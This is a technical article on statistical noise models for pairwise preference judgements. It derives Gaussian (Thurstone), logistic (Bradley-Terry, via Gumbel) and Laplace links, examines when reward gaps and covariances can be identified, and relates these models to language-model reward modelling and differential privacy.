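# Gaussian and Laplace noise models for pairwise preference judgements

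## Preference labels as noisy comparisons of hidden rewards

In a pairwise preference judgement, a judge compares two items and picks the better one. Psychologists have worked with such judgements since the 1920s, on questions like which of two tones sounds louder. Developers of language models now collect them in bulk for training. An annotator, a user or another language model compares two answers to the same prompt, and each recorded choice is called a label.

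Most statistical models of preference labels assume that each item has a true value nobody observes, and that the judge perceives this value with a random error and picks whichever item looks better at that moment. The distribution assumed for the error determines how to interpret the labels. It can be Gaussian (the bell curve) or Laplace (a sharper peak with heavier tails), though most models used in practice assume a logistic distribution.

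The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, with Gaussian errors. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a different formula for rating chess players, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace how that formula spread to wine tasting, animal behaviour and the training of language models.

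### One pair of answers, judged a hundred times

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. Answer A explains the scattering of light in three sentences. Answer B is longer and gets one detail slightly wrong. The same judge then compares the two answers a hundred times with no memory of earlier rounds, which is easy to arrange with a language model but only a thought experiment with a person. The judge prefers A 73 times and B 27 times.

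Each choice depends on the answers' latent rewards and on random noise. An answer's latent reward is an unobserved, fixed number, r_A for answer A and r_B for answer B, that says how good the answer is to this judge. The noise terms, e_A and e_B, take new random values at every showing and represent whatever varies between rounds, such as a lapse of attention or a passing taste for brevity. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap, written Δ. If A has the higher reward, the 27 choices of B are upsets, comparisons in which noise leads the judge to choose the answer with the lower latent reward.

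The judge prefers A whenever

r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B.

Moving the rewards to one side and the noise to the other turns this into

e_B − e_A < r_A − r_B = Δ.

On the left there is now a single random number, the noise difference. The chance that a random number falls below a given threshold is, by definition, its cumulative distribution function at that threshold. Hence

P(A preferred to B) = F(Δ),

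where F is the cumulative distribution function of e_B − e_A. This F is the link function, the curve that turns a reward gap into a preference probability. To choose a noise family is to choose F, and the labels depend on the noise in no other way.

Some properties of F don't depend on the choice of noise family. If the two noise terms are independent draws from one distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so equal rewards give an even split, F(0) = ½, and F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, also requires F to be continuous and strictly increasing, which rules out ties and means that any increase in the gap raises the probability. Any disturbance that affects both answers equally cancels in the subtraction, so a tired judge who marks both down by the same amount produces the same label as a fresh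 one.

The preference probability depends on the two rewards only through their difference. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the logistic case, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The same is true for any F. In language-model data, judges usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. The labels therefore give no evidence that an answer with a reward of 4 is better than an answer to a different prompt with a reward of 2.

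### What the upsets reveal

Noise in the judge's choices allows preference labels to carry information about the size of reward gaps. A judge who made no errors would always pick A over B if A had the higher reward, whether the gap was 0.01 or 100, so the labels would show only the order of the rewards. For example, if answers C, B and A had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their error-free labels would be the same as if the rewards were 0, 1 and 100.

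The order of the rewards is enough to pick the best answer from a list, but not always to choose between options that involve chance. Compare getting B for certain with a coin toss between A and C. Under the first set of rewards the two are worth the same, while under the second the toss is worth 50 and B is worth 1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that noiseless preferences over outcomes support only an ordinal utility function, which ranks outcomes but does not in general settle choices between risky actions. Reinforcement learning on a reward model raises the average reward of sampled answers, and that average depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

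Noise makes it possible to estimate the size of a reward gap, because upsets, in which the lower-reward option is chosen, become rarer as the gap grows. If the share of choices for A settles at p, then the gap is Δ = F⁻¹(p). Under the logistic link, upsets occur in 27% of comparisons at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2, and about 5% at a gap of 3. Gaps much larger than the noise are hard to measure because upsets are so rare. At a gap of 5 the rate is 0.7%, so a hundred labels have roughly an even chance of containing no upset, in which case they show little more than which reward is higher, as noiseless labels would.

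Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a formal version of this contrast for judges who compare sequences of actions. Endless comparisons with logistic noise of known scale determine the reward of every step that can occur, including the additive constant, because the judges may compare a sequence with an empty one, whose reward is zero. Noiseless comparisons always leave at least the scale undetermined, and in some environments they cannot rule out any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. The noisy data are less ambiguous because how often judges prefer one sequence to another depends on the size of the difference in reward.

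Preference labels determine reward gaps only relative to the noise, because multiplying every reward and every noise term by ten doesn't change which noisy reward is larger. The analyst therefore has to choose a unit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes the usual choice, writing the probability as F of the gap divided by a noise scale τ and setting τ to 1. A gap of 1 then equals one unit of noise scale and is not an absolute amount of helpfulness. A more erratic judge with the same underlying opinions would yield smaller gaps.

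Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data, and say that many other kinds of noise do not allow gap sizes to be recovered. That is right, although recovery is not limited to the logistic case. Any known, strictly increasing F can be inverted to recover the gap, including the Gaussian and Laplace links. Recovery clearly fails when the noise does not depend on the gap. If a judge presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the answers, every pair gives a 90–10 split, and the upsets contain no information about the size of the gap.

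The reward gap inferred from a preference split depends on the assumed noise distribution. A 73–27 split means a gap of about 1.0 under the logistic link and a different gap under another link, and the split itself does not favour either. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) argues that without assumptions about the noise distribution, noisy choices do not even establish which option the person prefers. For example, suppose whichever answer appears first gets a small boost, and A always appears first. Then F(0) is above ½, and a majority can choose A even if B has the higher reward. The paper proposes recording how long each choice takes, since a simple condition on response times lets choices reveal preferences without an assumed noise distribution.

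A different problem arises when the noise is larger on some comparisons than on others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden". In Xing's model, the reward gap is scaled by an attention multiplier before the logistic function is applied. A gap of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1 and a gap of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 both produce a 55–45 split. In the second case the answers differ a lot but the judge can barely see the difference, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. More labels of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases. The problem disappears if the multiplier is the same for every pair, because it then only changes the unit in which rewards are measured.

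### The logistic benchmark

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, π_A and π_B, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

Let each strength be the exponential of a reward, π = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by π_A. The result is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)),

which is the logistic link. The odds in favour of A are exp(Δ), so when gaps add, odds multiply. If judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model forces 9 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 90%. Other links force other figures. This matters because a single pair can never embarrass a link (every split corresponds to some gap), whereas a chain of pairs can. Yellott proved that two links allow the same sets of pairwise probabilities only if one is a rescaled copy of the other.

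Lambert presents Bradley-Terry as the standard basis for reward models, which are language models with an added output layer that gives each answer a single score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but keeps the Bradley-Terry link between rewards and labels. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes DPO as fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's reward is a multiple of the log-ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. The course uses the same framework for Elo ratings, which rank chess players and also chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. There the latent reward belongs to the whole chatbot, so the noise has to account for a good chatbot sometimes writing a bad answer.

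Which noise produces this link? One answer is independent Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell with a long tail to the right and cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−x)). The proof is short if one turns noisy rewards into waiting times. Define

T_A = exp(−(r_A + e_A)),

and T_B likewise. A higher noisy reward means a shorter time, so the judge prefers A exactly when T_A < T_B. For Gumbel noise the chance that T_A exceeds t is exp(−π_A t), with π_A = exp(r_A) as before. That is an exponential waiting time with rate π_A, the kind that describes radioactive decay. The chance that A's time comes first is the integral over t of the density of T_A at t, multiplied by the chance that T_B is still to come:

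∫ π_A exp(−π_A t) · exp(−π_B t) dt = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. Each standard Gumbel term has variance π²/6 (here π is the number 3.14…), so the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.81. A reward gap of 1 in the logistic model is therefore a little more than half a standard deviation of the noise difference.

Hamilton and colleagues attribute a psychological account of the two noise models to Thompson and Singh (1967), who treated an impression as the combined effect of many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, its distribution tends to a Gaussian, which would suit a judge who weighs everything in an answer. If it is the maximum, its distribution tends to a Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, which would suit a judge who reacts to the single most striking feature. Both results describe limits,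 and real annotators need not resemble either judge. Using Bradley-Terry also does not require assuming Gumbel noise, because the logistic link has justifications that involve no noise at all. Hamilton and colleagues include among these the multiplication of odds and the requirement that each item's total number of wins hold all the information about the strengths.

Yellott asked whether Gumbel noise is the only independent, identically distributed noise that leads to the logistic link, and for choices between two items it is not. (Yellott calls the Gumbel the "double exponential" distribution, a name that elsewhere often means the Laplace.) The mirror image of the Gumbel, with its long tail to the left, works equally well, and Yellott cites a 1964 construction by Laha that also works and resembles neither. These distributions all give the same link because a pairwise choice depends only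 on the difference of the two noise terms. Any distribution can be broken into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, and the phases cancel in the difference of two independent draws from the same distribution. Distributions with the same amplitudes but different phases therefore give the same link.

Choices among three items reveal more about the noise than pairwise choices do, because the winner has to beat two rivals at once. Yellott proved that the noise must be Gumbel if each answer's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in choices among three answers as well as two, which is the natural extension of Bradley-Terry. In a later note, Yellott found that this does not generalise to every noise type, because some pairs of different distributions give the same probabilities for all choices among three items. The Gumbel result still holds, but a dataset that contains only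 pairs can provide evidence for or against the logistic link, not evidence for Gumbel noise on the individual answers.

Gaussian noise is the important exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference of two independent random variables is Gaussian, both variables are Gaussian. Thurstone had assumed something similar in 1927, and his assumption was correct for the Gaussian distribution he chose.

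## Gaussian noise with a given covariance

A judge reads both answers in one sitting, so the same influence may distort the impressions of both A and B. The Gaussian model allows for this through a covariance matrix, Σ. For two answers, Σ contains the variances Σ_AA and Σ_BB and the covariance Σ_AB, which is the average of e_A·e_B. The square roots of the variances are the standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. Dividing the covariance by σ_Aσ_B gives the correlation ρ, a number between −1 and 1. Every noise term has a mean of zero, because a constant error in judging an answer would be part of its latent reward.

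### From the covariance matrix to the link

The judge prefers A when the noise difference e_B − e_A falls below the reward gap Δ. If the noise terms are jointly Gaussian, every weighted sum of them is Gaussian, and so is their difference. Its mean is zero and its variance is the average of (e_B − e_A)². Multiplying out the square and averaging each piece gives

s² = Σ_AA + Σ_BB − 2Σ_AB = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

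The standard deviation s is the spread of the comparison. Dividing the noise difference by s produces a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge prefers A when this variable falls below Δ/s. Hence

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(Δ/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is the Gaussian link, which statisticians also call the probit link.

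Suppose the reward gap is 1 and both standard deviations are 1. Without correlation, s² = 2 and s = 1.414, so the judge prefers A with probability Φ(0.707) = 0.760. A correlation of 0.5 cuts s² to 1 and raises the probability to Φ(1) = 0.841. A correlation of −0.5 raises s² to 3 and lowers the probability to Φ(0.577) = 0.718. At a correlation of 1, the noise cancels and the judge always prefers A. At −1, s = 2 and the probability is Φ(0.5) = 0.691.

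The same calculation can be inverted to infer reward gaps from labels. The judge preferred the shorter explanation of the blue sky 73 times in 100, which implies a reward gap of Φ⁻¹(0.73) = 0.61 standard deviations of the noise difference. The size of that standard deviation depends on the correlation between the two noise terms.

| Correlation | Spread s | Probability of A at a gap of 1 | Gap implied by a 73–27 split |
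|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.732 | 0.718 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1.414 | 0.760 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.61 |

Every row of the last column uses the same labels. Only the analyst's assumed correlation differs between rows, and this changes the estimated gap by a factor of 1.7.

### What correlation means for a judge

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives examples of positive and negative correlation between the errors in judging two items. A judge who looks at two handwriting specimens in an unusually generous mood sees a little more excellence in both, so the errors rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. The correlation is negative when a specimen that looks unusually fine makes the one beside it look worse by contrast.

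The effect of a mood is easiest to see if each noise term has a shared part and a private part, e_A = m + u_A and e_B = m + u_B. Let the mood m have variance τ² and let the private errors be independent, each with variance ω². Each noise term then has variance τ² + ω², the covariance is τ², and

s² = 2(τ² + ω²) − 2τ² = 2ω².

The mood cancels because it affects both answers equally. In the example with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5, it accounts for half of each variance, and only the other half can cause upsets. If a judge becomes moodier while the private errors stay the same, the correlation rises but every preference probability is unchanged, so moodiness does not make the judge more reliable. The table shows fewer upsets at higher correlations only because the total variance of each term is fixed at 1.

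Contrast enters the two terms with opposite signs, e_A = k + u_A and e_B = −k + u_B, so it doubles in the difference e_A − e_B. If k has variance κ², then s² = 2ω² + 4κ². An analyst who overlooks contrast will underestimate s and therefore the gap.

Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, where nothing else distracts the judge, and slight for complex specimens such as handwriting and children's drawings. Chatbot answers are more like handwriting than weights, which would suggest a correlation near zero once shared moods are set aside. But Thurstone said that his generalisation about contrast still had to be verified by experiment.

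If the labels come from many people, the noise also includes differences in taste, and the correlation describes how tastes for different items vary together. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) estimated such correlations from film ratings. The two *Kill Bill* films had a correlation of 0.57, and *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* had one of −0.45. A viewer who likes one *Kill Bill* film more than the average viewer does will probably like the other more too, and much of that shared enthusiasm cancels when the viewer chooses between them.

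### A ladder of five cases

Thurstone wrote the Gaussian link in reverse, solved for the gap, and called it the law of comparative judgement:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here S₁ and S₂ are the latent rewards of two items, r is the correlation between their noise terms, and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference between those terms. The number x₁₂ is Φ⁻¹ of the share of judgements in favour of item 1, so we can compute it directly from the labels. Each pair of items gives one equation, so n items give n(n−1)/2, but the rewards, standard deviations and correlations are all unknown. Thurstone set out five cases, which add assumptions to reduce the number of unknowns.

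| Case | What it assumes | Formula for S₁ − S₂ | Unknowns | Fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, unrestricted | One judge; each pair has its own correlation | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r₁₂σ₁σ₂) | 2n − 2 + n(n−1)/2 | No number is enough |
| I, common r | One correlation for all pairs | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| II | As above, with a group of judges | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) | 2n − 1 | 5 |
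| III | No correlation | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | Standard deviations nearly equal | 0.707 x₁₂ (σ₁ + σ₂) | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| V | Standard deviations all equal | 1.414 x₁₂ | n − 1 | 2 |

The unrestricted law has no unique solution because it has more unknowns than equations, however many items there are. Each pair of items gives one equation but also adds one unknown, the correlation between them. The rewards and standard deviations of the n items add another 2n − 2 unknowns, after one item is chosen as the origin and its standard deviation as the unit. Five items, for example, give ten equations for four rewards, four standard deviations and ten correlations. If all pairs are assumed to have the same correlation, five items give ten equations for nine unknowns, but four items give only six equations for seven unknowns.

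Case II keeps the formula but replaces one judge who repeats each comparison with a group in which everyone compares each pair once. Thurstone treated the Gaussian shape as part of the scale's definition for a single judge, but for a group it becomes an assumption about people. He thought the assumption safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Chatbot users could easily split this way, for instance between those who like long answers and those who can't stand them.

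Dropping the correlation gives Case III. Thurstone had derived this form first, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, where he remarked that correlated errors would make the numerical solution "unwieldy". Four items are now enough, since they give six equations for six unknowns. The standard deviations can still differ, so the same preference rate can correspond to different gaps in quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens of increasing quality, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the last. Their standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, B lies 1 above A, and C lies 1.5 above B. The judges prefer B to A in 71% of comparisons, and they prefer C to B equally often.

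Comparing A with C directly can reveal the difference. With these standard deviations, the judges should prefer C in 84.5% of comparisons. If all three specimens were equally hard to judge, two steps of 71% would imply 86.6%. Telling these rates apart reliably takes thousands of labels on that pair.

In Case IV the standard deviations still differ, but only slightly. If σ₂ is close to σ₁, the square root √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is close to (σ₁ + σ₂)/√2, so the equation becomes linear in the unknowns, which made such systems easier to solve by hand. The number of unknowns does not change. The approximation is good even with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.5, the largest difference Thurstone recommended, where it gives 1.77 and the exact value is 1.80.

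Case V makes all the standard deviations equal and uses their common value as the unit. One reward is fixed at the origin, so only the other n − 1 rewards are unknown. Edward Thorndike's scale for grading handwriting had already used this case, though without the theory behind it, according to Thurstone. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful. But Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, reported that Case V had been used quite often and reproduced observed preference rates rather well. In a companion paper, Mosteller found that if one item's standard deviation differs from the rest, that item is misplaced but the others keep their proper spacing.

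Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, applies Case V to the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities, pair by pair, as places to spend a term abroad. With Stockholm's reward fixed at zero, the model fits fifteen preference rates using five unknown rewards. The estimates are 0.561 for Paris and 0.982 for London, so the model predicts that a student prefers London to Paris with probability Φ(0.421) = 0.66. The observed share is also 66% if undecided students are split evenly. For London against Stockholm, the model predicts 84%, and the observed share is 86%. These rewards are in units of the spread s. In Thurstone's units, where each σ is 1, every gap would be 1.414 times as large.

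### What pairwise labels cannot show about Σ

Counting equations can rule out a unique solution but cannot prove that one exists. If all the items have the same reward, for example, every x₁₂ is zero and the standard deviations disappear from the equations, however many items there are. Some properties of Σ cannot be determined from the equations, whatever the rewards are.

One of them is its overall size, since rescaling the rewards and the noise together leaves Δ/s unchanged. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) fixes the unit by setting the spread to 1. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which allows each pair of chatbots its own spread, instead fixes the sum of the variances after subtracting the average noise. It adds this constraint because the estimates could otherwise shrink towards zero during fitting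 and cause numerical errors.

A less obvious ambiguity remains once the unit is in place. Choose any number c_i for each answer i, and add c_i + c_j to the entry of Σ in row i and column j. In matrix notation this replaces Σ by Σ + c1ᵀ + 1cᵀ, where c is the column of chosen numbers and 1 is a column of ones. The variance of answer i goes up by 2c_i, that of answer j by 2c_j, and their covariance by c_i + c_j. In the formula for s² the changes add up to

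2c_i + 2c_j − 2(c_i + c_j) = 0.

Every spread and every preference probability stays the same. The only restriction is that the new matrix must still be a possible covariance matrix. Cattelan gives an example with three items, starting with independent noise of variance 1 and taking c = (−1/8, 1/4, 1/8). The new variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. Items 1 and 2 now have a covariance of 0.125 and items 2 and 3 one of 0.375, while items 1 and 3 remain uncorrelated. Since s² is still 2 for every pair, no amount of choice data could distinguish the two matrices. Labels therefore can't establish that any of Thurstone's special cases holds for a judge. For example, labels that fit Case V perfectly also fit a whole class of matrices with unequal variances.

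Mosteller had found an important case of this in 1951. If all the noise terms have variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ) for every pair. Independent noise with variance σ²(1 − ρ) has exactly the same spreads. The method of Case V, which Thurstone had stated for uncorrelated noise, therefore also works unchanged for equally correlated noise. Mosteller regarded this as a great relief, because he thought attitude questions on a single topic were unlikely to be uncorrelated but could easily have nearly equal correlations, such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42. Earlier users had declared their items uncorrelated, but this did not affect their calculations.

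In the worked example, a gap of 1 with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.841. A gap of 1 with independent noise of variance 0.5 gives the same probability, as does a gap of 1.414 with independent noise of variance 1. The correlation matters a great deal if the analyst has measured the variances separately, for example from repeated scores for single answers. If the only data are pairwise labels and the correlation is the same for every pair, it affects only the choice of unit.

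The spreads would be identifiable if the rewards were known and unequal, but a preference rate determines only the ratio Δ/s. If each pair can have its own spread, a change in the spreads can offset a change in the rewards and leave the preference rates the same. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* nevertheless describes the spreads as identifiable, in contrast to Σ.

Suppose answers C, B and A have rewards 0, 1 and 2, with independent noise of variance 1. The judge prefers B to C in 76% of comparisons, A to B in 76%, and A to C in 92%. If A's reward rises to 3, the gap between A and B doubles and the gap between A and C grows by half. All three rates stay the same if the standard deviations of the noise differences for those two pairs grow in the same proportions and the one for B and C doesn't change. This happens when the noise variances of A, B and C are 5.5, 3 and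 1, the covariance of A and B is 0.25, and C has a covariance of 1 with each of the others. The same preference rates therefore fit both the original rewards, where A leads B by as much as B leads C, and the new rewards, where A leads B by twice as much as B leads C.

This freedom is limited because spreads behave like distances between points, so the spread between A and C cannot exceed the sum of the other two. In this example, the ratio of the two leads can be anywhere between one third and three. The order of the rewards does not depend on the spreads, since the answer that wins more than half its comparisons with another has the higher reward.

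Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved the general result that, for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of rewards and covariance matrices give the same pairwise probabilities, even after fixing the origin and the unit and choosing one representative from each class of equivalent matrices. Counting unknowns and equations, as Thurstone did, shows why. There are n − 1 gaps and n(n−1)/2 spreads to estimate, minus one unknown for the choice of unit, but only n(n−1)/2 equations. The unknowns exceed the equations by n − 2, which is zero for two items and positive for three or more.

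An unrestricted covariance Σ also weakens the model's predictions about chains of comparisons. If A is preferred to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at the same odds, Bradley-Terry predicts that A is preferred to C exactly 90% of the time, whereas the Gaussian model allows any rate from 75% upwards. The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality, s_AC ≤ s_AB + s_BC. It implies that Δ_AC/s_AC is at least (Δ_AB + Δ_BC)/(s_AB + s_BC), which lies between Δ_AB/s_AB and Δ_BC/s_BC, and both of these correspond to a rate of 75%. The rate can come close to 100% if the noise on A and C is almost perfectly correlated.

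Choices among three answers reveal more about Σ than pairwise choices do. Suppose answers A, B and C have equal rewards, so that every pair splits 50–50 whatever Σ is. If their noise terms are independent with equal variances, each answer wins a third of the three-way choices. If A and B have almost identical noise and C's is independent, C wins about half and A and B about a quarter each. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices determine both the rewards and Σ, up to the unit, the origin and additions to Σ of the form c1ᵀ + 1cᵀ. These additions cannot be recovered from choices among any number of answers, because such choices depend only on differences between the answers' noisy rewards. The film correlations therefore depend on the convention used to fix Σ, here that each of its rows sums to zero.

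Knowing which labels come from the same person also helps. If each judge compares all the pairs and has the same tastes throughout, the labels show how often a preference for A over B accompanies a preference for A over C. Cattelan reports that models for such data need n + 2 constraints, which matches the ambiguities already described: one constraint for the origin, one for the unit, and n for the numbers in c.

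Estimating Σ from pairwise rates can produce false correlations and less accurate predictions. In simulations by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, fitting a Gaussian model to pairwise choices produced correlations in noise that had none. When the noise was correlated, the estimates could depend on where the fitting procedure started. The same paper tested predictions on real preferences about films, jokes and sushi. The task was to predict which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. In all sixteen combinations of dataset and input features, the Gaussian model with a covariance matrix learned from pairs was less accurate than a logistic model with no correlations, by one to five percentage points. Training on best-of-three choices removed most or all of that deficit, but the gain over the logistic model was modest because differences in average popularity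 already accounted for much of what people chose in these datasets.

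## Laplace noise with a given scale

Gaussian noise makes very large errors almost impossible. Laplace noise leaves more room for them: an error of more than three standard deviations turns up in 1.4% of draws, against 0.27% for a Gaussian. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the distribution in 1774 as a law of errors and later replaced it with the Gaussian. Its density is

f(x) = (1/(2b)) exp(−|x|/b),

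which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale b is the average size of an error, ignoring its sign. The variance is 2b², so the standard deviation is about 1.41b. The chance of an error larger than t in either direction is exp(−t/b), so each further step of b divides that chance by 2.72.

### Two models with one name

When a judge compares two answers, "Laplace noise of scale b" can mean either that the noise difference e_B − e_A has a Laplace distribution of scale b, or that each answer has its own independent Laplace noise of scale b. The difference of two independent Laplace variables is not Laplace, so these two meanings give noise differences with differently shaped distributions. With Gaussian noise they would differ only in scale, because the noise difference would be Gaussian either way.

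Both versions appear in the literature under the name "generalized Thurstone models". In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) write F for the link and mention the Laplace as one choice of F, which makes the noise difference Laplace. In *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*, Vojnovic and Yun (2016) write F for the distribution of the noise on each item, so using a value of b from one paper in the other gives the wrong probabilities.

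The case of a Laplace noise difference is the easier one. At a positive gap, an upset occurs when the noise difference exceeds Δ, and the area under the density above Δ is ½exp(−Δ/b). Hence

P(A preferred to B) = 1 − ½exp(−Δ/b) for Δ ≥ 0.

Under the Laplace link with scale b, the preference probability for a negative gap Δ is ½exp(Δ/b). The upset rate halves each time the size of the gap grows by 0.69b, from 50% at no gap to 25% at 0.69b and 12.5% at 1.39b.

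If each answer has its own noise, the density g of the noise difference has to come first. A difference of x arises when one noise term is y and the other is y − x, so g(x) is the integral over all y of

f(y) f(y − x) = (1/(4b²)) exp(−(|y| + |y − x|)/b).

Take x above zero. While y lies between 0 and x, the two distances |y| and |y − x| add up to exactly x, and this stretch contributes x·exp(−x/b)/(4b²). Outside it, the sum grows by twice the distance from y to the nearer end, and the two outer stretches together contribute b·exp(−x/b)/(4b²). Adding the pieces gives

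g(x) = (1/(4b)) (1 + x/b) exp(−x/b).

The area under g above Δ is the upset rate, so

P(A preferred to B) = 1 − ½exp(−Δ/b)(1 + Δ/(2b)) for Δ ≥ 0.

This is the independent-Laplace link. Its slope at a gap of zero is 1/(4b), which matches the value Vojnovic and Yun list for pairs. The Laplace link is twice as steep there, with a slope of 1/(2b).

| Reward gap Δ | Laplace link | Independent-Laplace link |
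|---|---|---|
| 0.5b | 0.697 | 0.621 |
| b | 0.816 | 0.724 |
| 2b | 0.932 | 0.865 |
| 3b | 0.975 | 0.938 |
| 5b | 0.997 | 0.988 |

For the same gap Δ and scale b, upsets are 1 + Δ/(2b) times as common when each answer has its own independent Laplace noise as when the noise difference is Laplace. The 73–27 split in the blue-sky example therefore implies a gap of 1.03b with independent noise and 0.62b with a Laplace difference.

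Much of this discrepancy comes from the variance of the noise difference, which is 2b² in the first model and 4b² in the second. Raising the scale of the Laplace link to 1.41b makes the variances equal and lowers the probability at a gap of b from 0.816 to 0.753. This is still above the second model's 0.724 because the two curves have different shapes. At equal variance, upsets are less likely under the Laplace link for small gaps and more likely for gaps beyond about 1.7 standard deviations.

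Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, derived a lower bound that requires only the variance V of each noise term. The judge prefers the better answer with probability at least

½ + ½ min(2/3, Δ/√(6V)).

The bound applies to independent noise terms with a common log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. The Laplace density qualifies because its logarithm rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line. With b = 1 and a gap of 1, V is 2 and the bound is 0.644, below the exact value of 0.724.

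Because the log density of Laplace noise has straight sides, two different noisy impressions can give no evidence about which answer is better. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, and the judge's impressions of them are 10 and 9. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the 10 is 2.7 times as likely to belong to the better answer as to the worse one. Under Laplace noise the two possibilities are equally likely, because the errors add up to 16 either way (8 + 8 or 9 + 7). A proof in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) relies on a strict inequality that would favour the better answer here, but for Laplace noise the two sides can be equal, as in this example. The better answer still wins more often overall, because the impressions are not always both above or both below the two rewards.

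### Errors in one direction

The difference between two answers' noise terms can be Laplace-distributed even if the individual terms are not. This happens, for example, when the terms are independent exponential variables, each with mean b. Exponential variables are never negative, so the judge overrates both answers by b on average, and these equal average errors cancel when the two scores are subtracted.

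The proof uses the memoryless property of exponential variables. For B to win, e_B must exceed Δ + e_A. The probability that e_B exceeds Δ is exp(−Δ/b). If it does, the part above Δ is again exponential with mean b, so this part exceeds e_A half the time. The upset rate is therefore ½exp(−Δ/b), as in the Laplace link.

Subtracting the exponential errors instead of adding them gives the same link. The judge then never overrates an answer but may overlook some of its merits. Yellott gives another distribution whose differences are Laplace, and it is neither an exponential nor a mirrored exponential. Symmetric noise can also have Laplace differences. For example, if each noise term is the product of two independent standard Gaussian variables, the noise difference is Laplace with b = 1. So even a perfect fit to the Laplace link is not evidence that judges err in only one direction.

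With three answers, the choice probabilities depend on whether the errors are added to the rewards or subtracted from them. Suppose b = 1, A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. In pairs, A beats either rival 81.6% of the time. In a three-way choice, A wins 75% of the time if the errors are subtracted and 68% if they are added. Added errors lower A's chances more because either rival can get a large boost.

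Economists know the subtracting version as the exponomial choice model. Alptekinoglu and Semple (2013), in *The Exponomial Choice Model*, trace it to Daganzo's 1979 work and use it to set prices and choose which products a shop should stock. They argue that consumers' valuations have a long tail towards low values. The choice probabilities are sums of exponential terms, however many products there are, and the log-likelihood is concave, so the model is straightforward to fit. The noise family also affects pricing advice, because the best markup can rise with a product's expected value to consumers under the exponomial model, which cannot happen under the standard logistic model for several products.

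The version that adds the noise is used in differential privacy, which hides any one person's data by deliberately adding noise. To select an option, a computer adds exponential noise to each option's score and returns the option with the highest total. The scale is given here, because the computer sets the mean of the noise to twice the most that one person's data can change a score, divided by a chosen privacy parameter.

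*The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) proves that this procedure is equivalent to going through the options in random order, flipping a biased coin for each, and picking the first option whose coin lands heads. The best option's coin always lands heads, and the coin for an option that scores Δ lower lands heads with probability exp(−Δ/b). With two options, the worse one wins only if it comes first and its coin lands heads, which again has probability ½exp(−Δ/b). This would be a strange theory of human judges, since setting the coin's bias requires already knowing the gap, but it is a quick way to simulate labels.

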